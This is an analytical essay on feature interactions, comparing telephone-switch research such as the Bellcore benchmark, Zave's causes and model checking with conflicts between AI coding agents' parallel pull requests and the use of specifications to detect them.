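Textual conflicts are seldom listed as the reason for rejecting a pull request. Ogenrwot and Businge cite an estimate that such conflicts account for just over 1.1% of rejected agent pull requests. Alam and colleagues read 326 bug fixes that projects had closed without merging and sorted them into 12 categories by the main reason they were not merged. None of the categories was merge conflicts.

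The most common reason, in 22.1% of cases, was that another pull request had already solved the problem. Failed tests accounted for 18.1%, and wrong or incomplete fixes for 15.3%. Another 9.2% had lapsed through inactivity, 8.0% concerned problems that had become unimportant or obsolete, and 2.1% failed to build.

These figures are compatible with a 28% conflict rate among unmerged pull requests. A conflict can develop because a pull request is left unmerged for weeks while the shared code changes. A reviewer who already has a better fix has no reason to check whether the old one still merges.

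The 22.1% are collisions of a sort, because two people or agents did the same job at the same time. They waste effort, but they are not feature interactions, since only one of the changes enters the code. The failed tests are harder to interpret because Alam and colleagues did not separate patches that were faulty from the start from patches that worked until someone else's change was merged. The reasons for rejection also varied widely by agent. Test failures accounted for 50 of Codex's 91 rejected fixes but only 6 of Copilot's 148.

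### Parallel changes in a telephone switch

The engineers who wrote telephone features had this problem in their own code. *Mining Change and Version Management Histories to Evaluate an Analysis Tool* (Shao, Khurshid and Perry, 2006) summarises earlier research by Perry and others on the 5ESS, a telephone switch made by Lucent Technologies. The research covered the first fifteen years of one subsystem, on which up to 200 developers worked at a time. They built two versions of the product, one for the United States and one for other countries, partly from the same files. They extended the product by adding features, and divided each feature into smaller modifications and then into single edits of a file.

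For 12.5% of all edits, another developer edited the same file within a day. Only 3% of those edits physically overlapped, or about 0.4% of all edits. A single file had up to 16 modifications under way in one day.

The low overlap is not directly comparable with the rates for AI agents. The 5ESS version-control system kept the edits to a file in a single sequence, so developers did not merge separate copies. Each developer started from the previous developer's result and could see it.

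Files with more parallel modifications had more faults, even after the researchers allowed for each file's age, size and number of edits (p < 0.0001). Shao and colleagues call parallel change a significant cause of faults, but the correlation, though strong, cannot establish that. A file that performs a difficult, central function in the switch may have both more developers working on it and more faults.

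A later comparison suggests that both explanations are partly right. *An Empirical Study of the Effect of File Editing Patterns* (2012) reports that in three open-source systems, files that many developers edited concurrently had on average 2.46 times more future bugs than files without concurrent edits. But files that one developer edited in parallel with other files had 1.67 times more bugs than files edited on their own. So some of the extra bugs probably come from busy periods or divided attention rather than from clashes between different people's changes.

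Shao and colleagues believed that changes interfered much more often through the data those changes used than through overlapping lines. They had designed a tool to find such cases, but in 2006 they were still planning to count them.

### Clean merges that fail

Brun, Holmes and colleagues (2011), in *Proactive Detection of Collaboration Conflicts*, counted failures in all three layers. They repeated merges that developers had made in nine open-source projects, and 16% of the 3,562 merges had textual conflicts. For three projects with a usable test suite (Git itself, the programming language Perl and a database called Voldemort), they also built the merged code and ran the tests. The other six had no substantial test suite that they could run, so they could not check the behaviour layer in most of the projects.

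| Project | Merges | Textual conflict | Build failure | Test failure | Clean merges that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git | 1,362 | 227 | 2 | 53 | 5% |
| Perl | 185 | 14 | 7 | 51 | 34% |
| Voldemort | 147 | 25 | 15 | 5 | 16% |
| All three | 1,694 | 266 | 24 | 109 | 9% |

In this study, 133 of the 1,428 clean merges (9%) had build or test failures. Brun and colleagues write that 33% of 399 clean merges did, but their table shows that 399 is the number of conflicts of all kinds, including those 133. The longer version of the paper, *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks* (Brun, Holmes and colleagues, 2013), repeats the mistake.

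Perl had the lowest rate of textual conflicts and by far the highest rate of test failures. With only three projects this may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to use textual conflicts to estimate other kinds of conflict. The 20% rate among pairs of agent pull requests is consistent with very few failures in behaviour or a great many.

The 9% may also include failures that the merge did not cause. Brun and colleagues counted a merge as a test conflict if the merged code built and then failed its tests. They assumed in their discussion that developers record a change only when all their tests pass. If one developer's version was already failing, the merged version would probably fail too, and the method would wrongly count an interaction. Xia and colleagues had to correct nearly the same error in their first results for AI agents. The tests must also have missed some real clashes, so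 the true rate could be higher or lower than 9%.

These figures do not show whether agents cause more conflicts than people. Developers chose to make the human merges, often after some preparation, while Ogenrwot and Businge sampled agent work that nobody merged. They plan to add human pull requests from the same repositories, which would allow a fair comparison.

### Are semantic conflicts rare, or does review remove them?

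Semantic conflicts hardly ever appeared in the pairs of merged Django pull requests that Xia and colleagues examined. Either such conflicts are rare, or developers remove them before they reach the project's history.

Developers certainly remove textual conflicts in this way. Subramanian and colleagues collected pairs of agent pull requests that edited the same source file and were later merged by the projects. They replayed 5,936 of these merges, at a median of 0.02 seconds each, and found textual conflicts in 1,252 (21.1%). Since the projects merged both changes, somebody must have reconciled them or updated one of the branches first.

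In a pilot with 162 of the conflicts, the researchers compared the conflicting passages with the project's final code. The final code used the later pull request's version in about half of the passages they could locate. In 23.8%, it was neither side's version nor the two joined together, so the solution took some thought.

Developers probably treat semantic conflicts similarly when they notice them. A reviewer who sees that a function now returns cents will ask for a correction, and the merged pull request will show no sign of the problem. Brun and colleagues' higher rate is consistent with this, because they tested each merge as it first happened, before anyone could repair it. But the rate could also be higher because a merge can combine many changes from each developer, which gives it more chances to fail than a pair of single pull requests.

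Xia and colleagues' experiment also provides good evidence that any given pair of changes rarely interacts, since its agents wrote new patches that no earlier review could have repaired. The small share of pairs that edit a common file also suggests that interactions are rare, though changes in different files can interact too.

Both readings are probably true to some extent. A low rate per pair can still produce several interactions, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of changes. A project with 300 changes open at once has 44,850 pairs. If 7.38% of the pairs edit a common file, and one in 800 of those pairs interacts, the project can expect about four interactions, even if changes in different files never interact. With 30 changes open at once, the same rates give about one interaction for every 25 batches of that size.

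To measure the rate properly, researchers would need records of agents' parallel work from before review or repair, with a shared starting point and every patch intact, as Xia and colleagues call for. Merged history leaves out the clashes that reviewers caught. It does contain the clashes that nobody caught, but these turn up months later as ordinary bugs, with nothing to connect them to a pair of changes.

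Outages raise the same difficulty. If a service fails just after a company releases an AI-written change, investigators can't tell from the timing whether that change was faulty in itself or clashed with another one. They would have to run the system with each change removed in turn to find out.

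## Do the known causes of interactions predict new ones?

The known causes of feature interactions help reviewers decide what to check in a new change, but they seldom predict which changes will fail together. Telephone researchers began sorting interactions by cause in the early 1990s, and nearly every cause they listed also occurs in ordinary code. However, some causes are so broad that they also fit many pairs of changes that work well together.

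### Two lists of causes

Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues at Bellcore sorted example interactions by cause in *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond* (1993), because problems with the same cause may have the same solution. They also wanted other researchers to use the examples to measure how much of the problem a proposed method covers. Bredereke's *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements* (2002) lists the three main causes in their scheme as broken assumptions, limits on what the network supports, and problems common to all distributed systems.

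The benchmark has 22 numbered examples. According to Au and Atlee (1997), in *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions*, five involve one user and one part of the network, and eight involve several users and several parts. Four more are clashes between customers' features and the telephone company's own functions, such as billing.

Zave divides the causes more finely, into eight. Her FAQ sheet lists the causes and the telephone cases separately, and many cases fit more than one cause.

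### Assumptions that stop being true

In one of Zave's cases, Bob forwards all calls to Carol, and Carol blocks calls from Alice. When Alice calls Bob, the forwarding feature passes the call to Carol and replaces Alice's number with Bob's, because Bob is responsible for this part of the call. Carol's blocking feature checks the number, finds Bob's, and lets Alice through.

Zave describes this kind of cause as one feature filling a role that another feature refers to. Here the role is "the caller". Forwarding makes Bob the caller, while blocking relies on the caller being whoever started the call. In the slides *Feature Orientation Considered Harmful?*, Bredereke asks whether Alice should reach Carol in such a case, and notes that the answer depends on what "caller" means.

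A website can fail in the same way. Suppose one developer makes the site refuse requests from a list of abusive network addresses. Another puts a second server in front of the site to spread the load, and this server passes on every request under its own address. Each change works alone, but together they let abusive visitors through because the visitors' addresses no longer reach the check.

Another of Zave's causes is the use of a two-party protocol by more than two parties. Forwarding involves three parties, and the Intelligent Network handles it as two calls joined together. Bredereke points out that this lets a teenager get round call screening with a single line, by forwarding the home telephone to a number that a parent has blocked and then dialling the home number.

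Reversing the order of the two features causes a different problem. Suppose someone blocks long-distance calls from their own line, then visits a friend in a nearby town and forwards calls there. If the switch applies forwarding first, screening blocks every incoming call.

*Learning Feature Interactions With and Without Specifications* (Khoshmanesh, Yavuz and Lutz, 2021) describes a similar failure in an email program that researchers often use for testing. Encryption works when Alice sends Bob a message, but Bob's program then forwards the message to a third person, Carol. Bob doesn't have Carol's encryption key, so the program sends her the message as plain text.

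Features also rely on technology that later changes. Zave's example is a call waiting feature that pauses everything on the held call, which made sense when calls carried only voice. On a video call it also stops the picture, although only the sound needs to stop.

In code, the assumption can be about anything in the base system, however small. Khoshmanesh and colleagues give an example from BusyBox, which packs many Unix utilities into one program. Its command for listing files has optional features for sorting the files and for listing folders within folders. With both features on, the program fails to release some of its memory. A folder with three files shows how:

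1. The program reads the files in the order c, a, b, and links each one to the next. It also makes a table of the files, in which c comes first.
2. The sorting feature rearranges the table, so a now comes first. The links stay as they were.
3. The folder-listing feature releases the memory by starting at the first file in the table and following the links. It releases a and b, but never reaches c.

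Without sorting, the first file in the table was always the first in the chain, so the code that releases the memory was correct when its author wrote it.

### Several rules for one event

Some features make exceptions to more general ones. Zave describes a Quiet Time feature that asks callers whether their call is urgent and disconnects them if it isn't. A subscriber who also forwards calls from one person presumably wants to receive those calls. If Quiet Time acts first, it may disconnect that person. A similar problem can occur in an online shop if one change gives a business customer a fixed contract price and another takes 20% off every price during a sale. If the sale code runs last, it discounts the contract price too.

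Sometimes two features respond differently to the same condition. In another of Zave's cases, a subscriber's busy line triggers voice mail while a second feature is still ringing the subscriber's other telephones. In code, suppose that when a payment company is slow to respond, one change sends the request again and another sends it to a second payment company. If both requests succeed, the customer pays twice. Agents could easily create this situation if two people separately ask them to fix the same fault. Subramanian and colleagues found thousands of pull requests with nearly identical titles, which may include such cases.

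Zave also lists conflicting goals. For example, Bob wants somebody to answer his calls, so he forwards them to Carol, who has turned on Do Not Disturb because she wants quiet. Her telephone still rings because her Do Not Disturb doesn't apply to forwarded calls.

Conflicting goals have only a partial counterpart in code. Changes to one codebase usually serve one owner, who can choose between conflicting goals, whereas Bob and Carol are separate customers equally entitled to working features. The closest match is in software that connects people. For example, one change to a messaging app might tell senders when their messages have been read, while another lets people read messages without the sender knowing.

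### Scarce resources, signals and timing

Three-way calling and call waiting both need a circuit called a bridge, and in one of the benchmark's examples each line has only one. A subscriber who accepts a second call through call waiting therefore cannot start a three-way call. Programs compete for resources in much the same way. If a database accepts 100 connections at a time and two changes each open 60, either change works alone, but together they exceed the limit.

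The last of Zave's causes is a signal with more than one meaning. Suppose a conference system calls Alice at a number with a Find Me feature, which plays "please wait" while it searches for her. The system treats the announcement as a person answering and asks for a PIN. Nobody enters one, so the system hangs up before Alice can answer. Similarly, suppose a program's customer look-up returns an empty result when the customer doesn't exist. One change makes it also return an empty result when the database is slow, so that pages still load. Another change removes people from the mailing list if their look-up is empty. With both changes, the program removes real customers from the list when the database is slow.

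Bredereke counts twelve buttons, a hook switch and a few tones on a typical telephone, far too few for all the services, so telephone engineers had a reason to reuse signals. This shortage has no clear counterpart in code, because a programmer can create a new name or value whenever one is needed. Programmers still reuse signals, but usually out of habit or convenience.

The benchmark also includes timing problems. In one example, A calls B, finds the line busy, and asks the switch to call back when B hangs up. B hangs up and immediately uses another feature to return A's call. Each feature finds the other person's line busy, and this can happen repeatedly if both users try again. Two background jobs can get stuck in the same way if each locks one of two files, fails to lock the other, and tries again after the same delay.

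Internet telephony was an early test of whether the known causes would apply to a new technology. Zave expected it to relieve only one of them, the reuse of signals. Lennox and Schulzrinne, in *Feature Interaction in Internet Telephony*, agreed that richer signals would remove some old problems, because a device could state exactly where to transfer a call. They also expected new problems from companies with no incentive to cooperate and from amateurs who could write a feature in a few hours. These forecasts sensibly describe kinds of trouble but don't identify any particular pair of features that will clash.

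### Causes that fit too much

The code examples match the telephone causes neatly, but a cause that fits is easy to find once the failure is known. The $1,200 refund, the out-of-date price and the renamed Django helper from earlier experiments and examples all count as broken assumptions. Most of the other failures would too, because almost any edit changes something that other code might rely on.

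A forecast has to pick out the few pairs of changes that will fail. On the ordinary Django tasks that Xia and colleagues tested, a reviewer who treated every shared file as a likely sign of a broken assumption would have raised 417 alarms to catch one failure.

Testing a detection method on the Bellcore benchmark cannot settle whether it would find new interactions. Au and Atlee tried their own method on the benchmark's 23 interactions (one of the 22 examples contains two). Their software detected 11, and they hoped to reach 15 after finishing one of its checks. Seven of the remaining eight involved features or services that their notation could not describe. They missed the last, the callback problem, because their model did not include how long anything takes.

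This was a useful test of coverage and exposed a specific weakness in the method. But Au and Atlee knew each interaction before they looked for it, so a high score would not have shown that they could find one nobody had described.

### The contests of 1998 and 2000

Two contests came closer to a real test, because the contestants had to find the interactions themselves. *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000) describes the rules of the first, which had six contestants. The organisers published ten features in February 1998 and gave the contestants five months to analyse them. They then added two more features and allowed about two weeks to check these against each other and the original ten.

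*A feature interaction benchmark for the first feature interaction detection contest* (2000) adds that contestants had to use automated tools and look for interactions in the requirements, before anyone had built the features.

The tool that won the best-tool award simulated four telephone users. *Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking Experience Report* (du Bousquet, 1999) describes how the team wrote down properties that each feature should satisfy. The tool then generated sequences of calls and reported any violation. The team tested 78 combinations of one or two features, with around a million test cases for each.

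The tool reported 83 interactions. Du Bousquet writes that three-quarters were valid, meaning they were on the judges' list, and that 14 were invalid. These figures don't quite agree, since 14 is only a sixth of 83. The team also missed 19 interactions on the list. Whichever figure is right, the team found a little over three-quarters of the list, a good result for people who had to work out the interactions from descriptions.

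Most of the errors came from the properties the team had chosen. One feature, Teen Line, restricts outgoing calls during homework hours unless the caller enters a code. The team inferred that the subscriber should not pay for any call made during those hours without the code. But when the line forwards an incoming call, the subscriber pays for the forwarded part, so the tool reported an interaction. The judges considered it invalid, though a parent might object to the charge.

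The team also missed interactions because the descriptions omitted what ends a call. Hanging up does so for most features, but with call waiting it can be a step in handling two calls. Because of the omission, the team wrote no property about what ends a call, so even a million test cases could not expose the problem.

The results also depended on how the team combined the features. Suppose a subscriber has both caller display and call forwarding. When the switch forwards a call to another telephone, the display feature may still show the caller's number on the subscriber's telephone. This fault appeared when the team gave the two features equal priority, but not when forwarding had priority, because its output then replaced the display feature's.

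The second contest took place in 2000. According to the University of Stirling's contest page, it aimed to provide a simple comparison of tools and, ideally, a catalogue of interactions. The organisers also encouraged contestants to look for interactions among three features. After five months on the first set of features, contestants had two weeks to check two new ones, Call Transfer and Group Ringing, against them. Meanwhile, the organisers found that their own description of a basic call lacked a billing message for when a caller hangs up, and they corrected it (University of Stirling, 1999).

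*Results of the Second Feature Interaction Contest (Analysis)* (Kolberg, Magill and colleagues, 2000) reports several submissions. Calder and colleagues later wrote that the methods in the two contests had found unexpected interactions. This is probably the best evidence that telephone researchers could find new interactions before customers did. But it supports analysing the features' descriptions, which is much more work than consulting a list of causes. The contestants also had only a small set of features and months to study them.

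A method developed from a contest's results is harder to judge. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a paper from the 2000 workshop titled *A Detection Method Developed after a Thorough Study of the Contest Held in 1998*. Success on the 1998 features would be weak evidence for such a method, because its designers had already studied the results.

### The verdict on the first decade

In *Feature interactions in telecommunications systems* (1993), Cameron and Velthuijsen reviewed the existing approaches and found only partial solutions. About ten years later, Calder and colleagues still judged most experiments very limited, and most had used known interactions. They thought the pessimistic reading, that "we have failed thus far", was too simple because the research had greatly improved people's understanding of the problem.

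Calder and colleagues also counted publications. For every paper on methods that act while the network is running, there were about two on software engineering and four on formal methods, which analyse mathematical descriptions of the features. Formal methods had not yet delivered clear advances, so one could conclude that they had achieved the least for the effort put into them. But Calder and colleagues were also puzzled that so few researchers worked on runtime methods if these were as promising as they seemed.

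The ratio measures researchers' attention rather than success. It may not measure attention well, because telephone companies were reluctant to discuss their methods. Calder and colleagues assumed that companies had adopted some of the research, but could not tell how much it had helped.

### Learning from past products

Khoshmanesh and colleagues trained software on past interactions instead of relying on a list of causes. They used three small product lines (families of programs that share a set of optional features), each with six to nine features: the email program, a lift controller and a mine pump.

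The FINCH system finds the paths a computer can take through the code of existing products and labels each path as normal or failed. It then trains a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, on the functions and conditions along each path. When a developer combines features in a new product, FINCH uses the classifier to look for paths that resemble past failures.

The team tested prediction by removing one known interaction at a time from the training data and checking whether the classifier recognised it. The best of three types of classifier recognised every interaction. The other two recognised 86% of the email interactions and all of those in the remaining two product lines.

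The removed interactions were not entirely new, however. Five of the ten known email interactions involve encryption, so when the team removed one of these, the classifier could still learn from the other four. FINCH also needs the code of the combined product, so it cannot warn about two changes before somebody puts them together. It was also less reliable when the team hid a quarter of the test data. The best classifiers still scored above 90% on the email program and the lift controller, but the method failed on the mine pump.

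It would be harder to do the same for agents' pull requests. The encryption feature appears in many versions of the email program, so its past behaviour helps predict its behaviour in the next version, but a pull request is usually merged only once. A classifier would instead have to learn what kinds of change clash, and it would have few labelled examples because the merged history of most projects leaves out the clashes that reviewers caught.

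The team's second system, GOLDFINCH, looks for places where one feature stores a value in memory that another feature reads or overwrites, so it doesn't need a record of past failures. The team tried it on sample code for four known BusyBox bugs, and it found a connection between the features in three of them, including the sorting bug. The fourth bug was an unused variable, so there was no data flow to find.

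In a newer version of BusyBox, GOLDFINCH found that the features for listing folders and sorting files both changed the same variable. The team did not think this was a bug, but warned that later changes could turn it into one. Such a connection is a good reason to test two features together, though it doesn't show that they will fail.

### A checklist for reviewers

A list of causes is most useful as a set of questions. Does "caller", "user" or "price" still mean what it did before? Does anything else respond to the same event? Can an empty result now mean two things? The team that won the 1998 award might have found more interactions if someone had asked what ends a call, because the missing property concerned an assumption nobody had stated.

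None of these studies compared reviewers who had a list with reviewers who didn't, so this is a judgement about how the list would help. A long list could also waste time if reviewers applied every question to every pair of changes. It would make more sense to find connected changes first, as GOLDFINCH does, and use the questions on those.

The reviewer also has to know about the other change. Someone checking the refund page could ask whether the price function returns dollars, look at the copy of the code the agent started from, and correctly answer yes. They would find the error only by checking the version that now returns cents.

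## Can specifications and proofs find interactions before release?

Specifications and proofs can find interactions before release if someone has written down what each feature should do. Telephone researchers found known and new conflicts this way, mostly among small sets of features. Detailed specifications also help AI agents write code that fits together. But a proof covers only the properties its author stated, and many interactions involve something nobody thought to state.

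A specification is a statement of what a part must do and what it assumes about the rest of the system. A formal specification is written in logic or mathematics, so a computer can draw conclusions from it. Calder and colleagues sort the formal work on telephone features into three styles. Researchers state the properties a feature should have and look for contradictions, or describe its behaviour and look for general signs of trouble, or check whether a model of its behaviour has the stated properties.

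### A screened call that gets through

The earlier case of A, B and C is small enough to work through completely. A blocks outgoing calls to C, B forwards calls to C when busy, and A calls B. The usual notation is linear temporal logic (LTL), which makes statements about sequences of events. In LTL, G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". The two features make these promises:

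- φ1, for screening: G ¬reaches(A, C). A's call never reaches C's telephone.
- φ2, for forwarding: G ((calls(A, B) ∧ busy(B)) → F forwards(A, B, C)). Whenever A calls B and B is busy, the switch eventually forwards the call to C.

The call then goes as follows:

1. B is talking to somebody else, and A and C are not using their telephones. Neither promise has failed.
2. A dials B's number. The screening feature compares it with A's list, which contains only C, and lets the call go ahead.
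3. The call arrives at B's busy line. From this moment, φ2 requires the switch to forward it to C.
4. If the switch forwards the call, C's telephone rings and φ1 is false. If the switch never forwards it, φ2 is false.

Better programming cannot help, because both possible outcomes of the fourth step break a promise. Somebody has to weaken one of the promises, for example by letting B's feature forward only those callers who haven't blocked C.

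### Looking for a contradiction

In the properties-only style, a program looks for a contradiction between the two specifications without using a model of the switch. Felty and Namjoshi describe such a tool, called FIX, in *Feature Specification and Automated Conflict Detection*. Ideally, it would check whether any switch could satisfy both specifications whatever the callers do. The time needed for that check can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specifications, so FIX instead checks whether any sequence of events satisfies both.

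For the call from A to B, the simple question gives the wrong answer. Felty and Namjoshi met the same difficulty with a similar pair of features, and had to close three loopholes:

- A might never call B while B is busy, in which case neither feature has anything to do and both promises hold. FIX therefore considers only sequences in which both features come into play, again and again.
- Neither promise mentions that a forwarded call reaches its destination. If the switch forwards the call but C's telephone stays silent, both promises hold. Somebody has to add a system axiom, a rule about the base system that applies whichever features are present.
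- A realistic version of φ2 excuses the switch if A hangs up first. If A always hangs up in time, both promises hold. FIX ignores sequences in which such an excuse arises before the feature has acted.

Once these loopholes are closed, no sequence satisfies both promises, so the features conflict.

Felty and Namjoshi tried FIX on ten features from the standards of Bellcore (by then called Telcordia), using about 50 axioms. They compared all 45 pairs of features. Their table lists 75 conflicting pairs of properties, which affected 27 of the feature pairs. In a few hours of computing, FIX found most of the interactions listed in the standards and some new ones.

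More than half of the feature pairs conflicted, whereas only one of Xia and colleagues' 834 runs on ordinary Django tasks showed interference. Most of the ten telephone features control what happens to the same incoming call, so any two of them have many more opportunities to conflict than two typical changes to a website.

A conflict that FIX finds applies to every switch that obeys the axioms, however its programmers wrote the code. A "no conflict" result is much weaker. One of the ten features refuses calls from people who hide their number and plays them an announcement. When such a person calls a busy line that has forwarding, the switch cannot both refuse the call and forward it. FIX at first found no conflict and produced a sequence in which the switch forwarded the call while playing the announcement. No axiom excluded this because the announcement was new. Felty and Namjoshi had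 to add an axiom and update the old ones, and every new way for a call to end requires the same work. The ten features needed 13 of them.

### Looking for trouble in the behaviour

In the behaviour-only style, researchers describe each feature as a state machine, which lists the feature's possible states and the events that move it between them. A program then searches the combined machines for general signs of trouble, such as deadlocks, where two features wait for each other forever; loops, where they repeat the same steps without finishing; and nondeterminism, where the same event could lead to two different results and no rule chooses between them.

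This style doesn't require anyone to state what the features are for, so it can reveal interactions that nobody predicted. Calder and colleagues thought it might be the best of the three for this purpose.

Braithwaite and Atlee arranged the machines in a stack, with the basic telephone call at the bottom. Messages enter at the top, and each feature can pass a message on, remove it or replace it. When the basic call finds a busy line, it sends a message down the stack with its next step. Call waiting removes that message and starts its own sequence of steps. A forwarding feature lower in the stack therefore receives no notice that the line is busy. Each feature's table also records the resources it takes, such as the line's single bridge, so a program can find two features that need the same one.

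This style could easily miss the problem with A, B and C. If the screening feature checks only the number that A dials, it finishes at the second step. Both machines then run without deadlock, loops or nondeterminism while C's telephone rings. The call is a fault only because A didn't want to reach C, and the description of the behaviour doesn't include what A wanted. The conflict would appear as nondeterminism if the screening machine also checked where the call was going.

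*Detecting feature interactions with CÆSAR/ALDEBARAN* (Korver, 1997) examines screening together with abbreviated dialling, which lets a subscriber dial a short code instead of a full number. A call to a blocked number can get through if the switch checks the short code before expanding it. Korver concluded that formal verification offered more than simulation and testing even in this simple case.

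*Conflict Detection in Call Control Using First-order Logic Model Checking* (Layouni, Logrippo and Turner, 2007) reports that early researchers blamed most interactions on complicated orders of events, but later ones realised that many or most come from inconsistent specifications. If so, checking specifications for contradictions is a good first step, and it needs less detail than modelling behaviour. But some interactions do depend on the order of events, such as when two callback features keep finding each other's line busy.

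### Too many states

The remaining style combines the other two. Researchers build a model of the switch and its features, state the properties, and run a model checker, a program that explores every state the model can reach. If a property fails, the checker reports the steps that led to the failure. For A, B and C, these would be close to the four steps above. Felty and Namjoshi object that researchers have to describe every feature twice, once as properties and once as a machine, and that a failure may come from the particular model rather than the features themselves.

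A larger difficulty is state explosion, the rapid growth in the number of states as a system gets more parts. If a telephone has 10 states, four telephones together have 10,000. If each telephone also has three features with three states each, it has 270 states, and four such telephones have more than five billion. Many of these combinations can never occur, but the model checker has to compute which ones can.

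Researchers found several ways to reduce the work. If A lifts a telephone while D hangs up, either order of these events leads to the same state, so the program needs to explore only one order. *Feature interaction detection by pairwise analysis of LTL properties* reports that the numbers of states and properties to check quickly became unmanageable. Its remedies included using symmetry to apply a result about two subscribers to any other two with the same features. In *Automatic verification of any number of concurrent, communicating processes*, Calder and Miller used abstraction to extend results from a fixed number of processes to any number, which ordinary model checking cannot do.

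Faster computers helped too. In 1980, Bell Labs used an early checker on a model of an experimental telephone switch, but even the best machines of the time could not check it exhaustively. Over about two decades, better algorithms and hardware cut the time for a full check from seven days to seven seconds, according to Holzmann's *Software Model Checking*. Size limits from the telephone era are therefore a poor guide to what can be checked today.

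A complete search can still miss an interaction if it checks the wrong kind of property. The team that won the award in the 1998 contest used safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. *Validation against eventuality property* (du Bousquet, 2005) describes two callback features whose interaction such a property did not reveal. One of the features has to switch itself off after it has been active. Expressing this requirement fully takes an eventuality property, which states that something will eventually happen. No finite test can refute such a property, because the event might still happen after the test stops.

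### What a feature leaves unchanged

A specification of call forwarding states where the call goes but seldom what stays the same, such as who pays for the first part of the call or whether B's other features still apply. This is what logicians call the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything an action leaves unchanged.

The two obvious rules for handling anything a feature's specification doesn't mention both fail for telephone systems. If anything unmentioned may change, the program can avoid a contradiction by changing something irrelevant. If nothing unmentioned may change, the new feature contradicts the base system, as Areces and colleagues found when they added call screening.

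Too much detail causes the opposite problem, a false alarm. One property for the feature that refuses anonymous callers required that any other caller eventually hear ringing or a busy tone. FIX reported a conflict with forwarding, because the switch might forward the call instead. The standards already specified that forwarding should apply in this case, so the property was too strong. Felty and Namjoshi added an exception for lines with forwarding.

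Calder and colleagues single out a proposal by Robert Hall that removes many spurious alarms. Hall separates a feature's foreground, the behaviour it is meant to add, from its background, the ordinary behaviour that its description includes only for completeness. When one feature changes another's background, the change is usually harmless, so a program can set these cases aside and report the clashes between foregrounds.

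The frame problem remains in code, even though the version-control system records exactly which lines a change leaves alone. Unedited code can still behave differently after a change. In the earlier example of an online shop, the agent that changed prices from dollars to cents didn't edit the refund page, yet its change multiplied every refund by 100.

Writing a formal specification can reveal such a dependency before any program analyses the specification. Calder and colleagues cite the view that "accidental" correctness is a major cause of feature interactions. The BusyBox code that released memory was accidentally correct. To prove it correct, its author would have had to write down its assumption about the order of the files.

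### The PathStar code

Calder (1998), in *What Use are Formal Design and Analysis Methods to Telecommunications Services?*, listed practical weaknesses of formal methods. Most analyses could compare features only in pairs, modelling took a lot of time, and companies that supplied parts of the network might not share their specifications. Calder recommended giving up complete specifications and concentrating on critical or poorly understood components.

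At Bell Labs, Gerard Holzmann and Margaret Smith used a system called FeaVer to check a significant part of the call-processing software in the PathStar access server, a commercial product made by Lucent. *Automating Software Feature Verification* (2000) describes the system. Unlike most of the earlier work, FeaVer analysed the product's code instead of a description of the features.

Holzmann explains the method in four steps:

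1. An engineer states a requirement in LTL, for example that a call to a busy line with forwarding eventually goes to the chosen number.
2. Software reverses the requirement, so that it describes every way to break it.
3. The engineers derive a model from the program's source code, leaving out details that don't affect the requirement. Software can do much of this.
4. A model checker looks for any behaviour that fits both the model and the reversed requirement. Each one it finds is a violation, which the software translates back into steps through the source code.

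FeaVer kept the requirements and the latest results in a database, and engineers could start new checks from a web browser. This let them recheck the same requirements whenever the code changed, which matters because an addition can break a requirement that the code used to meet. Felty and Namjoshi also used specifications that the same project had developed from the Bellcore standards to test FIX.

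PathStar is good evidence that engineers could use these methods on a real product, but the code analyzed was small. *Software Model Checking in Practice* includes it among several analyses of at most a few thousand lines, then discusses a much larger Lucent library for mobile telephone calls. By comparison, the C compiler that Carlini's agents wrote has 100,000 lines.

The results also depended on the engineers' simplifications. Holzmann warns that a badly simplified model can produce false alarms or hide real errors. Every result also depends on assumptions about the environment, such as what callers and other equipment can do, and may not hold if those assumptions are wrong.

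### Two agents and one specification

*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested whether detailed specifications help AI agents write compatible code. Each of the 51 tasks was to write a class, a group of functions that share stored data. Two agents each wrote half of the functions without communicating, and a program joined the halves.

The experiment deliberately gave the two agents conflicting instructions. One always had to store data in lists, and the other in dictionaries, which look items up by a name or number. Neither could see the constructor, the code that sets up the shared data. For comparison, a single agent without these instructions wrote the whole class and could see the constructor.

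Chacón Sartori then removed detail from the specification step by step. A full description might include "add to the job_listings list", whereas a simplified one read "Publish positions". The table gives the average share of tests that passed with Claude Sonnet 4, a standard that is easier to meet than completing whole tasks.

| Specification | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with examples | 89% | 58% |
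| Full descriptions without examples | 78% | 43% |
| Simplified descriptions | 66% | 37% |
| Function names and inputs only | 56% | 25% |

Both columns fall by about 33 percentage points, so much of the missing detail would have helped even an agent working alone. The pairs' scores fell more in relative terms. They passed about two-thirds as many tests as the single agent when the specification was fullest and less than half as many when it was barest. The pattern was nearly the same with a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

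The pairs did worse even with the fullest specification. To find out why, Chacón Sartori let both agents see the constructor in another experiment with 50 tasks. Averaged over all four levels of detail, the pairs passed 57% of the tests and the single agent 72%. Chacón Sartori takes this as evidence that working independently lowers the pass rate, apart from any effect of the artificial instructions. But the paired agents still had opposite instructions about lists and dictionaries, which may account for part or all of the remaining gap. Two agents without such instructions would have been a better comparison.

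A third agent then tried to combine the two agents' halves and fix the conflicts between them, on 53 tasks where the two had written from names and inputs only. When the third agent had the same bare specification, its code passed 53% of the tests, with or without a report listing the conflicts. When it had the full specification, its code passed 89% without the report and 82% with it.

Chacón Sartori concludes that a full specification is enough to recover from the failed combination. A simpler explanation is that the third agent ignored the two halves and wrote the class from scratch, in which case the first two agents would have contributed nothing. A single agent with the full specification passed 88% of the tests, almost the same share as the third agent.

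The short messages in Xia and colleagues' study, which prevented most failures, described a finished change, so the agent knew which name or argument to use. Chacón Sartori's conflict reports, which didn't help, showed that one half used a list and the other a dictionary, but the agent still needed a way to decide which was right.

### Finding conflicts without running the code

The conflict reports came from static analysis, which examines code without running it. Chacón Sartori's detector compares the structure of the two halves for signs of conflict, such as one half using a variable as a list and the other using it as a dictionary. It doesn't use an AI model, so it costs almost nothing to run.

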